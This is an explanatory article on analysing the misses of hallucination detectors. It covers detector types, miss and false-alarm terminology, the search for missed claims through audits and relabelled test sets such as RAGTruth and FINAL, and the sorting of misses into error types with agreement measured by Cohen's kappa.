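# Error analysis of hallucination detectors: which false claims they miss, why, and how the misses guide retraining

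## Hallucination detectors and what counts as a missed case

A hallucination detector is a program that checks whether a source text supports a claim made by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The source may be an article that the model summarised, a company's policy page or a set of search results. Language models sometimes write fluent statements that the source doesn't support, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers use detectors to catch these statements before anyone relies on them. Researchers also call detectors factual-consistency classifiers, fact verifiers or groundedness checkers.

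A hallucination detector can reject a supported claim or approve an unsupported one. Rejecting a supported claim leads to a retry or a needless warning for the user. Approving an unsupported claim is usually worse, because it "ships a hallucination with an approval stamp on it" (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*). Error analysis of detectors is mainly the study of which unsupported claims they approve and why.

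### One source and four claims

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from customer support. The source is a four-sentence policy on a free trial. It sets the trial at 14 days, limits a promotional extension to the free-trial plan, admits only new users who have verified their identity, and allows one extension of seven days. A customer asks for the rules, and a language model answers with several claims. "The free trial lasts 14 days" matches one sentence of the policy, and "Verification is not required" conflicts with another. The policy neither supports nor contradicts "the trial includes priority email support." It does support the claim that verified new users can get one extra week, but a reader has to combine three of its sentences to see this.

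A detector takes in the policy and a claim, often with the customer's question, and returns a verdict. Many detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, a fixed cut-off between accepting and rejecting. Some detectors judge a whole answer as one claim, while others judge each sentence or each sub-claim, meaning a single fact within a longer claim. The example uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and a language model answers from them.

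### The main kinds of detector

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) survey the field and separate detectors that need only text from those that also use the probabilities or activations of the model that wrote the claim. Providers of commercial models rarely give the access that the second group needs. The five kinds of detector below need only text.

An entailment classifier scores a whole claim in one pass. It derives from models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained such a classifier, with 770 million parameters, on about 35,000 examples, and merged "contradicts" and "neither" into a single label, "unsupported". The model scores each pair of document and claim, and a claim passes if the score exceeds 0.5 for at least one document. This takes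 little compute, but the score doesn't show which word made a claim fail or, when an unsupported claim passes, which word should have made it fail.

Taggers mark the specific words that are unsupported. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model to copy out each unsupported string and name its type, and a smaller model to label every token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer as supported or not. In their training data, when a line of code calls an invented function from a real library, the correct mark covers only the function's name.

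The simplest detector to set up is a general language model with a prompt, known as an LLM judge. Do Rosario and Atef told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to judge only from the evidence and to reject a claim if any materially important part of it was missing, contradicted or numerically wrong. The model gave a one-word verdict, and its provider releases no probabilities, so an engineer has no threshold to adjust. *HalluScan* (2026) raises the more basic concern that the judge is itself prone to hallucinate, and lists the computation it requires as another drawback. Judges nonetheless do well against trained detectors. On a benchmark of long documents, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that a prompted judge caught 82% of hallucinated answers and a fine-tuned model caught 77%. About 60% of each detector's rejections were correct.

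Other systems split an answer and check each part. In the pipeline of Yu and colleagues, a language model first breaks the answer into sub-claims without seeing the source. A judge then compares each sub-claim with overlapping windows of the source, and afterwards with the whole source, because the evidence for claims like the extra week may not fit in any single window. The pipeline rejects the answer if any sub-claim fails. When no source is supplied, pipelines of this kind search the web for one, as *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. Researchers disagree on how much the splitting helps. Tang and colleagues found that it changed GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered that of their own best model by 1.4, at two to four times the cost. Yu and colleagues found that their pipeline caught 72% of hallucinated answers, compared with 63% for a single direct prompt. Both results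 may be right, since Tang and colleagues mostly checked single sentences and Yu and colleagues checked whole answers.

The last kind of detector uses no source. SelfCheckGPT, the best-known example, has the model answer the same question several more times and tests whether the new answers agree with the original. In the version that Yu and colleagues ran, a judge compared the original answer with each of ten new ones and recorded 0 for agreement, 1 for disagreement and 0.5 for no verdict. An average above 0.5 meant rejection. The method assumes that invented claims vary more between answers than correct ones do. A mistake that the model repeats in all ten new answers therefore passes the test, which is why Belikova and Rykov call consistency only an indirect proxy for support.

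### Unsupported and untrue

A claim can be true and still count as a hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source that dates Google's founding to 2001 and an answer that correctly dates it to 1998. Under the usual convention for detectors, which the paper shares, the answer is unfaithful because it contradicts the source, and the detector should reject it. A model can also repeat a misleading source accurately and be wrong about the world, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats as a separate case. Under the same convention, the detector should accept that claim.

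One reason to judge only whether the evidence supports a claim is that fact-checking systems often take their evidence as given. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) therefore prefers the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". Judging support also meets a practical need, since a customer who asks about a subscription wants the terms in the current policy, whatever a language model may have learned about similar plans.

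*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standards formally. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the answer, and write R ⊨ c when R gives sufficient evidence for c. An answer is unfaithful if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold. It is factually incorrect if it contains a claim that R contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c) or a specific, checkable claim that is false. The standards agree on a plain correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They disagree on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. For example, if the reference answer to "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" is just "Shakespeare" and a model adds that Shakespeare came from Stratford, its answer is unfaithful but factually correct.

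An entailment classifier compares a claim only with the reference, so it cannot tell a true addition from a false one. A language model can judge either whether the reference supports a claim or whether the claim is correct, depending on the prompt. When Valjakka and colleagues changed the prompt from asking about support to asking about correctness, most of the judges they tested moved closer to human labels of correctness. So accepting the same claim may count as an error on one test set and a success on another, even if both sets are labeled correctly.

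### Contradiction and unsupported addition

Unsupported claims are either contradictions or unsupported additions. "Verification is not required" is a contradiction because it cannot be true if the policy is true. "Priority email support" is an unsupported addition because the policy neither establishes it nor rules it out. In the notation above, a contradiction means R ⊨ ¬c, while an addition means that neither R ⊨ c nor R ⊨ ¬c holds. More detailed typologies subdivide both categories.

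Without explicit instructions, judges tend to treat missing evidence as refutation and so report too many factual errors. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, therefore gives its judge a strict rule. If a claim gives a founding date of 1850 and the evidence gives 1920, the verdict is "refuted"; if the evidence contains no date, the verdict is "insufficient".

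A detector can also fail the other way, by looking only for conflict with the reference. In one experiment in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges compared claims with a reference text. The panel accepted all 300 clean claims, but also 42 of 300 claims to which the experimenters had appended false material. The reference did not mention the added material, so a consistency check found no conflict. Binary labels like MiniCheck's make this failure hard to notice because they group contradictions and unsupported additions together as "unsupported".

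Many papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for this distinction, but the meanings vary. Chen and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" for a failure to reproduce what was in the model's training data and "intrinsic" for anything that contradicts or goes beyond the source.

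### Four outcomes, two sets of names

Once the standard is fixed, every verdict falls into one of four categories. Statisticians name them according to which class is "positive", meaning what the test is meant to detect. For a hallucination detector the natural choice is "hallucinated", but some authors choose "supported", which changes all four names.

| The source… | The detector… | Outcome | Name if "hallucinated" is positive | Name if "supported" is positive |
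|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not support the claim | rejects it | catch | true positive | true negative |
| does not support the claim | accepts it | **miss** | false negative | false positive |
| supports the claim | rejects it | **false alarm** | false positive | false negative |
| supports the claim | accepts it | correct acceptance | true negative | true positive |

The term "false negative" can refer to opposite errors in different papers. *VeriTrail* (2025) uses it for a claim that its detector wrongly labelled "Fully Supported", which is a miss. In *TinyV* (2025), which is about programs that check a model's answers against known solutions, it means a correct answer that the program rejected, which is equivalent to a false alarm. Tang and colleagues code "supported" as 1, which would normally make a miss a false positive. The terms "miss" and "false alarm" avoid this confusion.

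With "hallucinated" as the positive class, recall is the fraction of all hallucinated claims that the detector catches, and precision is the fraction of the claims it rejects that are hallucinated. The overall miss rate is one minus recall. Do Rosario and Atef call it the false-verification rate, and Zheng and colleagues call it the False Support Rate. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to check claims from memory alone, it accepted 89% of the unsupported ones.

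Recall varies just as widely among detectors that do have a source. Yu and colleagues ran several on the same 408 answers. Vectara's commercial entailment scorer caught 27% of the hallucinated answers, the tagger LettuceDetect 23% and SelfCheckGPT 14%. Each was right in at least 84% of its rejections. Their own splitting pipeline caught 72%, and 98% after they replaced its small language model with a stronger one. Vectara's scorer caught 61% on a larger set of 2,675 answers, so none of these figures should be read as fixed for a type of detector.

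The threshold accounts for part of the variation. If a detector accepts every claim that scores above 0.5, raising the threshold to 0.8 catches some false claims it had missed but also rejects some true ones it had accepted. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold for SelfCheckGPT that gave the best balance of precision and recall on their data. With that threshold, it caught over 90% of hallucinated answers on one benchmark, but only about one in five of the answers it rejected was hallucinated. However, Tang and colleagues observed that most detectors return scores near the ends of the range, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

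A detector can also have high recall without being able to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones. Kovács and colleagues measured a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 for a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on answers written as computer code. Half of the answers in that test contained a hallucination, so a program that flagged every answer would have scored the same.

### Equal scores, different misses

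Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides these differences. Take two invented detectors and 1,000 claims, of which 200 are hallucinated.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 180 | 120 |
| Misses | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 80 | 20 |
| Correct acceptances | 720 | 780 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

Both detectors are right 900 times, but B misses four times as many hallucinations. Researchers often prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on hallucinated and supported claims, which is 90% for A and 79% for B. But balanced accuracy doesn't always reveal such a difference. In a test by do Rosario and Atef, 495 claims were given to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a much cheaper commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. Averaged over eleven datasets, their balanced accuracies were 73.83% and 73.27%,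 a gap well within the noise. Yet of the 198 unsupported claims, Astra accepted 28 and Jev 46. Jev labeled more claims "supported" overall, so its higher success rate on supported claims offset its lower rate on unsupported ones. The two models had 24 of these misses in common.

Detectors with equal recall can still miss different kinds of false claims. Suppose 50 of the 200 hallucinated claims contain a wrong number, and an engineer adjusts detector B until it, too, has 20 misses and 80 false alarms. A's misses might be 5 wrong numbers and 15 errors of other kinds, while all 20 of B's are wrong numbers. B would then accept two in five of the wrong numbers and catch every other kind of error. Any score computed from the four boxes would be the same for both detectors, so someone has to read the missed claims to find the difference.

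## Collecting missed cases and confirming that they are real

A detector's output does not distinguish the false claims it missed from the claims it correctly accepted, so researchers have to find the misses another way before they can study them.

### One miss in 91 accepted answers

Suppose a language model writes 10,000 answers, of which 500 (5%) are hallucinated. The detector catches 80% of the 500 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500, so it flags 400 hallucinated answers and 475 sound ones, and accepts the remaining 9,125. The 100 hallucinated answers it misses make up 1.1% of those it accepts.

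Almost half of the flagged answers contain a hallucination, but an engineer reading accepted answers at random has to get through about 91 to find one that the detector missed. A sample of 100 accepted answers has a one-in-three chance of containing no misses. Collecting 50 misses, a modest number to sort into types, means reading about 4,560 answers. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed about four minutes for each of the difficult claims they checked by hand. At that pace, finding 50 misses would take about 300 hours. The search would take even longer with a better detector, because if this one caught 95% of hallucinations, only one accepted answer in 362 would be a miss.

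The reader's mistakes also matter more when misses are rare. Someone who wrongly finds errors in 2% of the sound answers would report about 180 false misses in addition to the 100 real ones.

### An audit of 606 flagged claims

Flagged claims are much easier to collect, so many error analyses start with them. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did an unusually thorough one in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and checked each against passages from the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). They repeated this three times with each of four retrieval methods, then read all 606 claims that the detector had flagged on its first pass. Of these, 284 were hallucinations, 235 agreed with the guidelines and had been flagged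 by mistake, 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline.

The audit gives a good picture of false alarms, but it doesn't cover hallucinations that the detector accepted every time, because none of those are among the 606. This also limits the reported recall. The 284 hallucinations were repeats of 59 distinct ones, and a single run caught between 36% and 41% of the 59. But the list of 59 includes only hallucinations that the detector flagged at least once, so the four retrieval methods together were certain to catch them all. Masimov and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is "recall-limited by construction".

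Some misses can still be recovered from such a list. The four retrieval methods checked the same claims, and only 31 of the 59 hallucinations were flagged by all four. Each of the other 28 was missed by at least one method.

To find out about the rest, the team had to read claims that the detector had accepted. They drew 300 of these and got a second verdict on each from GPT-5.4, which disputed 11. A practising internist then read the 11 disputed claims and 89 of the 289 undisputed ones, without seeing either model's verdicts. Three of the disputed claims and two of the undisputed ones were wrong. One of the wrong claims gave a threshold for the atrial rate as 175 beats per minute, but the guideline gives 170.

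Five errors in 100 claims would suggest an error rate of 5%, but the disputed claims were heavily over-represented among the 100. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) ≈ 3.2%,

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. This is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, and it is easy to confuse with the share of wrong claims that the detector accepts. The detector accepted 14,274 claims in all, so 3.2% projects to about 452 wrong ones, more than the 284 it caught. On these figures its recall would be about 39%, and the interval allows anything from 23% to 75%. The estimate is rough, since it rests on five errors and one reader, who judged whether the claims were clinically correct and not whether the guidelines supported them. Still, a detector whose accepted claims are 97% correct may be missing most hallucinations.

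### Reading where two detectors disagree

The internist's results also suggest that reading only the claims on which the two models disagreed would have overlooked about two thirds of the misses. The internist found three errors among the 11 disputed claims and two among the 89 undisputed claims checked. Disputed claims were wrong twelve times as often, so reviewing them turned up many more misses per hour. But there were 289 undisputed claims in all, and two errors in 89 imply six or seven in the whole group.

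A second detector helps less the more misses it shares with the first. In the comparison by do Rosario and Atef, GPT-6 Astra and Jev shared 24 misses. Using Jev to check Astra would therefore have found only the other 4 of Astra's 28 misses, while using Astra to check Jev would have found 22 of Jev's 46. The table below shows the effect on the 10,000 answers. In its last two rows, the second detector wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. In the third row, it catches 80% of the first detector's misses, as it would if the two made their errors independently. In the last row, it catches one in seven, as Jev did with Astra's.

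| What the engineer reads | Answers to read | Misses found | Misses per 100 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged answers | 875 | 0 | 0 |
| All accepted answers | 9,125 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Accepted answers that an independent second detector rejects | 531 | 80 | 15 |
| Accepted answers that a similar second detector rejects | 465 | 14 | 3 |

Even in the worst case, reading cases where detectors disagree is nearly three times as productive as reading cases at random. However, it finds only misses that some other detector can already catch. The resulting sample is useful for finding examples and training on them, but it can't show how common each type of miss is. A random audit can show this for the traffic it samples, though it may contain no examples of types that are rare there.

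### Labeled test sets

In a labeled test set, people have already marked which claims the source supports, so the misses are the unsupported claims that the detector accepted. Because the labels don't depend on the detector's verdict, a test set avoids the problem of the cardiology audit. Its bias comes from how its makers found enough hallucinations to fill it.

One way to collect hallucinations is to tell a language model to produce them. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on HaluEval, a test set made this way, and it reached an F1 score of 99.6%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.) On two test sets of naturally occurring hallucinations, the same kind of classifier scored between 66% and 69%. Hallucinations produced on request are evidently easy to recognise, so the few that a detector misses may have little in common with those it misses in actual use.

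To raise the proportion of natural hallucinations in their test set, Chen and colleagues chose questions on which a model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. This leaves the models' answers unaltered, but it favours hallucinations worded differently from the reference. An answer that differs from the reference by only one digit would probably not pass the filter.

*FaithBench* (2024), a test set of summaries, used disagreement among detectors to find hard cases. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), it includes ten summaries of each of the 75 articles whose summaries had most often divided a group of detectors. Detectors get only about half of the cases right. *FaithBench* warns that a ranking of detectors on such hard cases doesn't hold for all cases. It offers plenty of difficult misses for error analysis, but few that all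 the detectors in the group got wrong.

### When the label is wrong

A miss in a test set is real only if the label is right. If annotators label a supported claim as unsupported, a detector that correctly accepts it is scored as having missed a hallucination. If they overlook a hallucination, accepting it is a real miss that goes uncounted, and rejecting it is scored as a false alarm.

Annotators make both kinds of error because the work is hard. Chen and colleagues gave 18 annotators two rounds of training on long sources, after which a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The team eventually collected up to six labels per sentence.

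In RAGTruth, a widely used collection of answers, annotators marked unsupported spans (stretches of words) but overlooked many. The company Blue Guardrails had two people independently re-annotate 408 of the answers, which raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865, and released the result as RAGTruth++. Yu and colleagues compared detectors on these 408 answers. Under the old labels, most of the hallucinations those detectors missed would not have been counted as misses.

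Yu and colleagues then re-annotated all 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test portion to create RAGTruth-Enhance. Two people could not easily read everything from scratch, so a language model audited each answer first. The original label stayed if the model agreed with it. The model disagreed on 1,546 answers, which two of the researchers reviewed independently before discussing any differences. The new labels mark 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans as the original labels did. Of the answers originally marked as clean, 676 are now labeled as having at least one hallucination.

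*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gaps in DeFacto, a set of summaries with human-written descriptions of their errors. The team used DeFacto to build a test set called FINAL. They doubted that more human annotators would find many errors the first ones had missed, so they prompted GPT-4o to list every possible error, accepting that many suggestions would be wrong, and then removed the wrong ones by hand. The number of errors grew by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto had labeled consistent, 128 contained an error.

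The reviewers could not settle every suggestion. One source said that "the time came" for an astronaut to leave the space station, and the summary said that the astronaut had left. Another summary called an accident "serious" when the source said only that people had needed hospital treatment. Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 181 doubtful examples like these. Two people both reviewed 150 examples and agreed on 88% of them.

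Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels of both kinds. They had four language models judge 1,749 claims from 14 datasets and explain each verdict. For about 40% of the claims, at least one model contradicted the human label. They used three more prompts to check each dissenting explanation for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the source. Two annotators read the 344 claims that had a dissenting explanation that passed all three checks. They concluded that 117 of the labels were wrong and that 159 claims were ambiguous. One ambiguous case depended on whether "United" and the "Red Devils" were the same football club. The remaining 68 were real errors by the models.

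So when a model contradicted the label and gave a convincing reason, the model was clearly wrong only one time in five. That proportion doesn't apply to all apparent errors, because the three checks had already removed the cases with poor explanations. Wrong and ambiguous labels made up 16% of the 1,749 claims, but Seo and colleagues point out that this figure can't be taken as the rate for the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the claims.

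The team corrected the wrong labels, set the ambiguous claims aside as GrayFacts, and named the remaining 1,590 claims ClearFacts. The cleaning moved the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine models. It also removed many cases that had been wrongly counted as misses. In one group of news summaries, the number labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, and the number labeled supported rose from 47 to 62. A detector that accepted most of those summaries would have had far fewer misses under the new labels.

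### Letting a language model propose the errors

All of these projects except RAGTruth++ used language models to choose which labels people should recheck. This saves a lot of reading, but it can bias the new labels toward errors the models can detect. Suppose annotators overlooked 100 errors and a language model can detect 60 of them. Reviewers confirm those 60 and add them to the test set, while the other 40, which an error analysis most needs, stay hidden. The same model, tested on the added errors, will then catch all 60, even though its recall on the 100 overlooked errors is 60%.

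FINAL is open to this objection, because GPT-4o proposed the new errors and was also one of the four models tested. Any advantage this gave GPT-4o did not put it ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 67% of the errors in the finished test set, compared with 51% for GPT-4o with the same style of prompt. The test set also omits any errors that neither the original annotators nor GPT-4o noticed, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues say there are probably some.

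Seo and colleagues left the four proposing models out of their ranking for this reason, which is sensible but may not go far enough. The ranking still included o1, which overtook MiniCheck and was made by OpenAI, the developer of two of the four proposers. A general language model had already proposed every correction they made, so models that reason in a similar way could be expected to gain more from the cleaning than a small specialised classifier. The new ranking may well be more accurate than the old one, but the experiment can't show how much of the change came from better labels and how much from labels that favour language models.

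The results also depend on the proposing model's bias. GPT-4o was looking for errors in FINAL, so its suggestions could only raise the error count. Without examples in the prompt, most of the models that Seo and colleagues tested accepted around 80% or more of the ambiguous claims, and the team's cleaning mostly reduced the number of claims labeled unsupported. Neither project alone is enough to conclude that human annotators are too lenient or too strict.

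Human review is badly needed to catch bad suggestions. When Qwen2.5-32B labeled new answers under RAGTruth's rules for *LEMON* (2026), a check of a sample showed that it mostly erred by marking too much. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three language models judged 176 answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean, and called 74%, 78% and 98% of them hallucinated. The paper leaves open whether the annotators had missed errors or the models had flagged sound answers. Both are likely, given the gaps in RAGTruth's labels.

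A suggestion can also sway reviewers, especially if it is fluent. Yu and colleagues report that their auditing model flagged 1,546 answers and that 1,546 answers ended up with labels different from the originals. If both counts are exact, the two reviewers changed something in every answer they were shown. The original labels may have been that poor, but the reviewers' decisions should be checked when they never overrule the model. Agreement between reviewers, like the 88% for FINAL, doesn't rule out this influence, because both had read the same suggestion. The internist in the cardiology study avoided it by reading the claims blind.

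Answers that the model does not flag also need checking. Yu and colleagues inspected a random sample of 70 answers on which the model and the original annotators agreed, and found the labels more than 98% accurate, which means at most one was wrong. An error rate of one in 70 would mean about 16 wrong labels among the 1,129 answers whose labels were unchanged, a small number compared with the corrections they made. Random sampling is the only part of the procedure that can reveal errors that both the model and the annotators missed.

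### How little two good detectors overlap

Even with perfect labels, one detector's misses don't reliably predict another's. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five detectors on 14 datasets. The two best had almost the same balanced accuracy, 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 77.4% for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. But of the claims that at least one of these two flagged, both flagged less than 50% on five datasets and less than 65% on nine. The overlap was lower where fewer than a quarter of the claims were unsupported, as is usual in practice.

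These figures mix correct flags with false alarms, so they don't directly measure how far the misses differ. The results on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts, measure this more directly. GPT-4 Turbo correctly accepted 68% of the supported claims there and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck had nearly the opposite rates and the same balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo thus missed almost half of the unsupported claims and MiniCheck about a third, so at least roughly 15 of every 100 unsupported claims were missed by GPT-4 Turbo but caught by MiniCheck.

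Godbole and Jia warn that a developer who relies on one detector to study a language model's errors may see a biased subset of them. On a set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the best system's error rate by 12 percentage points, while a smaller MiniCheck model with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11. The choice of detector would change which errors the developer found and how serious they seemed. Anyone trying to improve a detector faces the same problem. A list of misses collected from GPT-4 Turbo on ExpertQA would include many false claims that MiniCheck already catches and omit any that only MiniCheck accepts.

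## Sorting missed cases into types

An engineer who wants to improve a detector needs to know whether it mostly accepts wrong names, wrong numbers or invented details. This is hard to see in a list of 200 misses until someone has sorted them by type. Two people can easily sort the same list differently, so the categories need testing too.

### From notes to categories

An analyst starts with a first batch of perhaps 50 misses and writes a short note on what went wrong in each. Each note should cover a single error, because a detector can catch one error in a text and miss another. About 45% of the summaries in FINAL contain more than one error. Suppose a detector missed these five errors, which Peisakhovsky and colleagues give as examples of mistakes in news summaries.

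| Source | Summary | Analyst's note |
|---|---|---|
| 89 of 157 school closures were in rural areas | "Almost half" were in rural areas | Wrong proportion |
| A charity needs a further £750,000 to buy a wood | The campaign aims to raise £1m | Wrong amount |
| The campaign will start on Tuesday | The campaign has started | Future event told as past |
| An attack on a man outside a bank | A stabbing outside a bank | More specific than the source |
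| A player beat Scott Noppert to a world title | Noppert is Australian | Nationality added |

The analyst then merges similar notes into categories. The two wrong figures form one category, the two added details form another, and the wrong tense may join other errors about time. Each category needs a definition and a rule for doubtful cases, such as whether "stabbed" alters the word "attacked" or adds to it. One workable rule is to count an error as an addition if the summary and the source could both be true, and as an alteration if they couldn't. "Stabbed" is an addition because a stabbing is a kind of attack. "Has started" is an alteration because a campaign can't have started if it is still due to start on Tuesday.

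The categories will suit the first batch well because the analyst made them from it, so a fairer test uses a fresh sample. Two people work from the written definitions and assign a type to each miss ("code" it) without conferring. Their disagreements show which definitions are unclear. They revise those definitions and test them on another fresh sample, because they wrote the new wording with the previous sample in mind. Once agreement is good enough, they code the remaining misses and settle any differences by discussion or a third opinion. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) used a majority vote among three people to rate the quality of sub-claims, without telling them which system had written each one.

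### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Simply counting how often two coders agree can be misleading. If each of them called 90% of the misses "additions" at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each type. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

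In this invented example, two people sort 100 misses into additions, alterations of something in the source, and compositions, which wrongly combine facts that are each correct.

| | Coder 2: addition | Coder 2: alteration | Coder 2: composition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: addition** | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| **Coder 1: alteration** | 2 | 16 | 7 | 25 |
| **Coder 1: composition** | 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
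| **Total** | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

The coders agree on 57 + 16 + 7 = 80 cases, so p_o is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445, which gives

κ = (0.80 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445) ≈ 0.64.

The coders rarely agreed on the composition category, although the overall kappa looks respectable. At least one coder chose composition for 23 misses, but both chose it for only seven. Fourteen of the 20 disagreements are between alteration and composition. The coders could write a clearer rule for telling the two apart or merge them. Merging would raise kappa to 0.88 but lose a distinction that might matter for retraining. The whole table is worth publishing along with kappa because it shows which categories the coders confused.

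The correction for chance can be large. In the study by Magomere and colleagues, three annotators judged whether sets of sub-claims were complete and whether each sub-claim was clear. All three agreed on about 81% of the judgements of each kind, but Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two coders, was 0.5 for completeness and 0.7 for clarity. Kappa was probably lower for completeness because most of the sets were complete, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance.

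### Three questions about the same miss

Typologies often put labels like "wrong number", "matched words" and "evidence not found" in one list, although the first describes the error in the claim, the second describes what the detector seems to have done, and the third identifies the stage of the system that failed. All three can apply to the same miss, so an annotator who has to pick one will choose more or less arbitrarily.

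Magomere and colleagues report a miss by their system, which splits a sentence into sub-claims, retrieves passages for each, and uses the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck to compare each sub-claim with its passages. The system accepted a sentence saying that Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honors there in his postgraduate studies, which the test set labeled unsupported. The retrieved passage described Taylor as a Fellow of the college who had received three high honors.

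| Question | Answer for the Taylor claim | What the coder needs |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the claim? | Wrong relation: "attended" instead of "was a Fellow of" | The claim and the source |
| What does the detector seem to have done? | Matched the name, the college and the honors, and took fellowship for attendance | A guess, unless further tests confirm it |
| Which stage failed? | The verdict, and possibly the splitting or the label | The output of every stage |

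The stage that failed is the hardest thing to determine in this case. Magomere and colleagues attribute the miss to the verdict, but they also note that the system could have split the sentence and didn't. They cite the same case as one where the label is debatable. The label should be checked first, because if it is wrong, there was no miss. Submitting "Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons" to MiniCheck as a separate sub-claim would test whether splitting mattered. If MiniCheck still accepted it, better splitting would not have helped.

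In another of their cases, a clumsy sentence described the footballer Mauro Icardi as a Galatasaray player borrowed from the French club Paris Saint-Germain "and the Argentina national team." The system split this into three sub-claims, one of which was that Icardi was on loan from the Argentina national team, and MiniCheck accepted all three. The evidence mentioned no such loan, which was reason enough to reject the sub-claim without the world knowledge that Magomere and colleagues say MiniCheck lacked, namely that national teams don't loan out players. The splitting step was also partly at fault, because the sentence probably meant that Icardi played for Argentina as well.

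Splitting a sentence into claims incorrectly can also cause false alarms. One tested system split a correct sentence about Harrison Ford's parents into claims that included his father being a former radio actress, and the verifier rejected the sentence.

The sorting also needs a rule for when to count a miss as a retrieval failure. In their last case, the system accepted that the baseball pitcher Eric Hacker was a free agent as of March 2023, based on passages about earlier periods. This was the detector's error, although a coder might call it a failure to find the right evidence. The detector was supposed to judge the evidence it had, which did not cover March 2023, so its verdict was wrong whatever else was available. A sensible rule is to count a miss as a retrieval failure only if retrieval failed to find a passage that would have changed the correct verdict.

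### Describing the error in the claim: AggreFact

Most older typologies describe the claim. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), Tang, Goyal and colleagues surveyed earlier researchers' error types for AggreFact, a collection of nine datasets of summaries. They found 16 types, many of them overlapping, including negation, pronoun, number, quantity, entity and event errors. They reduced these to four by asking whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic and whether it is in a noun phrase or a predicate.

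An intrinsic error misrepresents words from the source, and an extrinsic error adds words that a reader can't verify from the source. A noun-phrase error affects a subject, an object or the object of a preposition. A predicate error affects the main verb or closely related words such as adverbs. A separate "entire sentence" type covers cases where annotators marked the whole sentence as wrong.

These types apply to any error in a summary, whether or not a detector missed it. They make datasets easier to compare, but they lose detail. For example, a "magnitude-7.5 earthquake" in a summary can count as an extrinsic noun-phrase error, so a wrong number falls into the same category as a wrong name.

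Converting the old labels also showed how little earlier teams had agreed. The XSumFaith and FRANK datasets cover the same summaries, yet their proportions of error types look very different after conversion. Part of the difference comes from the conversion, because FRANK's categories don't match the new ones exactly. For example, FRANK has a separate type for information from outside the article, but some of its "entity errors" also fit that description. Tang, Goyal and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the teams had drawn the boundaries between types differently. In 98 cases, the teams even disagreed about whether a summary was consistent with its source.

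Experts did not always agree either. XSumFaith reported a kappa of 0.80 with three trained annotators, while CLIFF, a dataset that two experts labeled word by word, reported 0.35 on one set of news summaries and 0.45 on another. The annotators had different tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank the teams, but they show that a typology can seem clear and still be hard to apply.

### FINAL's four types of miss

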